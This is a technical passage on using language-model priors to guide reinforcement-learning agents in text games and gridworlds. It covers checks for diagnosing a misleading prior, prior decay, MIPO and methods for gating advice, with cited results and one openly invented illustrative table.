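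Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six negotiation and scheduling environments and found that transfer similarly depended on structure. Training on one game improved performance in others with a matching structure. Training on one broad game with several issues to settle helped in nearly all the others, but training on games unlike the rest did not transfer.

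## Detecting and correcting a misleading prior

When an agent does badly on new tasks, a developer needs to know whether the prior or the learned values are at fault before choosing a remedy, because weakening the prior helps if the prior is wrong but makes the agent worse if the problem is in the values.

### Four checks

The first two checks need no training, so they should come first.

1. Take a few solved episodes of the new tasks, from a walkthrough or a person's play. At each step, record whether the needed command is among the prior's top *k* and how the Q-values rank it.
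2. Let the prior play alone on training tasks and on held-out tasks, and compare it with random choice.
3. Train the learner with a uniform prior and test it on the same held-out tasks.
4. Vary α and *k* in the full agent.

Golchha and colleagues used solved episodes to fine-tune the language model that guides their ScienceWorld agent, then checked how highly the model ranked the needed commands. The needed command ranked 7.4 on average among about 2,000 valid ones, and the top 50 included 99% of the relevant commands from the solution.

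Such a high average can hide the absence of a command needed to solve the task. If each step of a 30-command solution has an independent 99% chance of coverage, the list covers the whole solution 74% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 21%. In one printed example, the guide selected eight of the solution's ten commands but left out "focus on soap in kitchen" and "move soap in kitchen to metal pot". The task may still be solvable without a missing command if there is another solution.

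The next table shows an invented example. Two agents each win 20% of 200 held-out tasks. Each task requires six particular commands in a row, with 50 commands to choose from. Both agents apply the KL-penalty rule to the prior's top five commands, with α = 0.1.

| Check (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed command in the prior's top 5 | 80% of steps | 97% of steps |
| Needed command has the highest Q-value on the list, if it is there | 98% of steps | 70% of steps |
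| Prior alone, training tasks | 19% | 19% |
| Prior alone, held-out tasks | 3% | 18% |
| Uniform prior, held-out tasks | 34% | 4% |
| Weaker prior, α = 0.02 | 23% | 12% |
| Stronger prior, α = 0.5 | 9% | 26% |
| Longer list, *k* = 15 | 36% | 14% |

Agent A has a bad prior. If leaving a needed command off the list always loses the game, 80% coverage at each of six steps limits the agent to 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the tasks, however good its value estimates are. Lowering α barely helps, because the agent still can't choose a command that isn't on the list. Lengthening the list or removing the prior helps a lot.

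Agent B's problem is inaccurate Q-values. Its prior covers the commands needed to win 83% of the tasks, but the Q-values rank the needed command first in only 70% of steps, which gives about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of doing so at all six steps. The agent improves when it relies more on the prior, and a longer list hurts because it adds commands whose values the network misjudges.

If the learner with a uniform prior never earns a reward, as happened to Yan and colleagues' plain DQN in ALFWorld, the third check shows that the agent needs the prior to explore, but not that the prior is right about the new tasks. A prior that does worse than random choice is steering the agent away from the right commands. If both the coverage and the Q-value ranking are good and the agent still loses, α is probably too high for the gaps between the Q-values. With 200 tasks, chance can produce differences of up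 to about 8 points.

### A floor under every command

The uniform mixture mentioned earlier is the simplest protection against a prior that gives the right command almost no probability. With 10% uniform probability over 50 commands, every command keeps a prior of at least 0.002, so a Q-value lead of about 6α outweighs any prior. Without the mixture, a command with a prior of one in a million would need a lead of up to 13.8α.

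The floor wastes moves early on, when the prior makes most of the choices. A tenth of moves are now random, and the chance of a 20-move game without a random move is only 12%. The floor makes correction possible but slow, because the agent tries a command whose probability is at the floor about once in 500 visits. With ScienceWorld's 2,000 valid commands, it would be once in 20,000.

An agent can waste fewer moves if it stops favoring options it has already tried. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Luijkx, Ma et al., 2025) applies this idea to robots. A language model proposes several ways to handle an object, such as grasping a box from the top or the side. The robot picks one with probability proportional to exp(β*V*) × *c*, where *V* is the option's learned value and *c* shrinks each time the robot picks that option, down to a fixed minimum.

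### Lowering the prior strength over time

Lowering α during training lets the agent rely on the prior at first and on its values later. At α = 0.5, a Q-value lead of 1 can overturn a prior ratio of about 7, and at α = 0.1 it can overturn a ratio of about 22,000. But a lower α also amplifies errors in the values. An error of 0.1 changes the odds between two commands by a factor of 1.2 at α = 0.5, 2.7 at α = 0.1 and 22,000 at α = 0.01. An agent that finishes training with a tiny α therefore gets almost no guidance from the prior on a new task, where its values are least reliable.

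Performance can also fall as the prior fades. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a PPO agent for cyber operations learns first from a language model and then increasingly from the environment. Its performance dropped below the language model's as the guidance weakened. Decaying the guidance multiplicatively slowed the drop but did not prevent it.

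*ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a larger language model that had already learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. A smaller student model learns to imitate this teacher, and during training the weight on imitation falls linearly while the weight on reward rises. The table gives success rates for two sizes of student.

| Student and task | Teacher | Reward only | Imitation only | Fading imitation |
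|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, ALFWorld | 76.6% | 31.3% | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| 1.7B, WebShop | 82.0% | 47.7% | 77.3% | 89.1% |
| 4B, ALFWorld | 80.5% | 76.6% | 80.5% | 85.2% |
| 4B, WebShop | 75.8% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 78.9% |

In the last row, the student did better with reward alone than the teacher did, and imitating the teacher hurt its performance even as the imitation faded. Switching abruptly from imitation to reward halfway through training also did worse than switching gradually.

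The best initial strength for a prior depends on how it might be wrong. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a system that chooses which language model answers each request, starting from a prior based on past requests. Whatever its strength, a prior built from the wrong kind of request did no worse than having no prior, but one that ranked the models in the wrong order did more damage the stronger it was. Each request is a single decision with immediate feedback. A misleading prior would probably do more harm in a text game, where it can keep the agent from ever reaching a reward.

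### MIPO

Instead of weakening a wrong prior, an agent can correct it. Xiong and colleagues do this by fine-tuning the language model on a world model's value estimates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Adaption for Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Action Space*, use the agent's own policy. Their method, MIPO (mutual-information regularized policy optimization), trains a Q-network, a policy and a prior that starts as a pretrained language model. The Q-network and the policy see the text and a knowledge graph, which is a list of facts such as "white onion, fridge, in". The prior sees only the text. Training repeats three steps:

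1. Update the Q-values, counting the KL penalty as a cost.
2. Update the policy to maximize the Q-value minus the penalty.
3. Refit the prior to the policy's recent choices, averaged over whatever the text leaves out:

$$p_{new}(a|\text{text}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a|\text{text},\text{graph})\big]$$

Suppose that two equally common kitchens have the same text, but the onion is in the fridge in one and on the counter in the other. The policy opens the fridge 90% of the time in the first kitchen and 10% in the second. The refitted prior for opening the fridge is 50%, whatever probability the language model originally gave it, so the agent is no longer penalized for departing from the original prior. The remaining KL penalty is about 0.37 in each kitchen. Its average is the mutual information between the action and the graph, which measures how much the agent's choices depend on facts outside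 the text.

Wang and colleagues prove that repeating the steps never lowers the expected reward minus the penalty. The reward itself may not rise, because refitting the prior reduces the penalty even if the agent plays no better. Refitting can also entrench a mistake by making a needed command even less likely under the prior if the agent never tries it.

MIPO was tested on cooking games in TextWorld, with 100 training tasks and 20 held-out tasks at each of four difficulty levels. The prior came from DistilBERT, a small language model, and depended on how similar its encodings of each command and the text were. The table gives average points over three runs, except for the prior alone, where the number of runs isn't stated.

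| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| Learner without a language model | 3.29 | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.46 |
| Learner limited to the commands a frozen model rates highly | 2.94 | 1.77 | 0.99 | 2.59 |
| MIPO | 3.53 | 1.94 | 2.57 | 2.95 |
| Learner without a language model, held-out tasks | 2.73 | 1.77 | 1.47 | 2.25 |
| MIPO, held-out tasks | 3.12 | 1.94 | 2.16 | 2.64 |

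The frozen model hurt the learner at three of the four levels, so its preferences were misleading there. MIPO's leads over the plain learner and over a version with the same penalty but a frozen prior were both largest at level 3, where the prior alone did worst. When GPT-2 replaced DistilBERT at that level, MIPO still scored 2.44, while the learner limited by the frozen model fell to 0.12. MIPO also led on the held-out tasks, but Wang and colleagues caution that this may only reflect better learning on the training tasks.

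In VirtualHome, one instruction was to put a water glass in a particular cabinet. The model's similarity score was 0.90 for walking to the cabinet and 0.80 for walking to the glass, although the agent has to go to the glass first. With MIPO's softmax temperature of 0.04, the initial prior makes walking to the cabinet about 12 times as likely as walking to the glass. MIPO nevertheless scored 18.5 on tasks with one instruction, compared with 5.1 for the plain learner.

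MIPO still needs a hand-tuned α, which falls from 0.5 to a final value. Of the final values tested, 0.15 worked best at level 1 and 0.25 at level 4, where the prior alone was strongest. Each TextWorld run took between 5 and 45 hours on one graphics card, but the trained policy no longer needs the language model.

### Suggestions that the learner can ignore

Jain and Grossmann's PPO agents receive the language model's suggestions as part of their observation. Every five steps, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes a map drawn in text characters, the goal and the agent's last five actions, and suggests the next action. A flag marks whether a suggestion is present. The table compares this setup with one that uses perfect suggestions from a planner.

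| BabyAI task | No suggestions | Llama 3 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

On the easiest task, suggestions only sped up learning. On the hardest task, suggestions every ten steps gave a result of just 18.9%. Adding the instruction text to the agent's input lowered the result from 29.5% to 20.4%, although it made little difference to the agent without suggestions. Some of the gain may therefore be luck.

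Jain and Grossmann checked 30 suggestions by hand and found that 73% matched the best action and 76% reflected a correct reading of the map. With such a small sample, the true share of best actions could be from about 55% to 85%. On the door task, perfect suggestions added 22 points but Llama 3's added only one, so the agent gained little from advice that was wrong perhaps a quarter of the time.

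The method also takes about a million queries for a run of 5 million frames with a suggestion every fifth frame. Jain and Grossmann did not test their agents on changed tasks. An agent that has learned to trust good suggestions would probably keep following suggestions in an environment where they were bad.

### Estimating when to trust the model

Several recent methods adjust the language model's influence from one situation to the next. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, base it on the model's own certainty, an approach they take from *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024). A fine-tuned BERT reads each situation eight times, with a random tenth of its units switched off each time. The program averages the eight distributions, rescales their entropy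 to a number *H* between 0 and 1, and mixes:

$$\pi(a|s) = (1-H)\,p_{LM}(a|s) + H\,\pi_{agent}(a|s)$$

In a MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door, this agent succeeded 99.9% of the time on a 4×4 grid and 99.7% on an 8×8 grid, compared with 94.0% and 72.3% for a version without the uncertainty estimate. BERT had learned from a planner's optimal moves on an 8×4 grid, so only the grid size changed. All the results come from one random seed. Low entropy shows only that a model is confident, so a model that confidently picks the wrong key would still get almost full control.

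A badly framed prompt could make the learner do worse than one with no language model, unless the learner compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes this comparison for single decisions with immediate rewards, and gives the predictions less weight as real data accumulate. In ALFWorld, by contrast, an agent may not find out whether a suggestion was good until the end of the game.

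*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses the learner's uncertainty instead. Its PPO agent plays Frozen Lake and queries a language model for a move only when the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold. This brought no real gain on new maps of the same size as the training maps. When agents trained on 8×8 maps played smaller ones, PPO alone earned a reward of about 0. Adding a language model with 32 or 72 billion parameters raised the reward to 0.95 on 4×4 maps and 0.58 to 0.68 on 7×7 maps, but with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters it stayed at about 0.

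The threshold did not contribute to that success, because the agent was uncertain at every step on the smaller maps and always asked the language model. The language model was in effect playing the game, with PPO's move as a suggestion in its prompt. Monteiro and colleagues report that language models alone also fail, but only on larger maps, so it is unclear how much PPO contributed on the smaller ones.

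In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) treat asking for advice and following it as separate decisions. Their agent asks only if the predicted gain exceeds the price of a query, and then checks the advice against its learned values. They ran it in BabyAI with Qwen2.5 models as advisers, 20 times per setting. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter adviser, with queries counted over 60 games.

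| Agent | Go to an object: return | Queries | Harder version: return | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always asks | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Asks when the predicted gain is high enough | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking the language model for advice was worse than never asking, so the advice was misleading on average. Asking selectively helped on the first task but not on the harder one, and it did no better than the much simpler method of making the same number of queries at the start of training. In a test with deliberately corrupted advice, the check against learned values let through 47% of the bad advice and rejected about a third of the good. When half of the advice was corrupted, the agent scored slightly higher without the check. The agent's returns were so low that its learned values were probably too inaccurate to judge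 advice.

Shihab and colleagues also moved the goal partway through a run to see how the agent would cope. By then the agent had used almost all of its queries, so the test was inconclusive.
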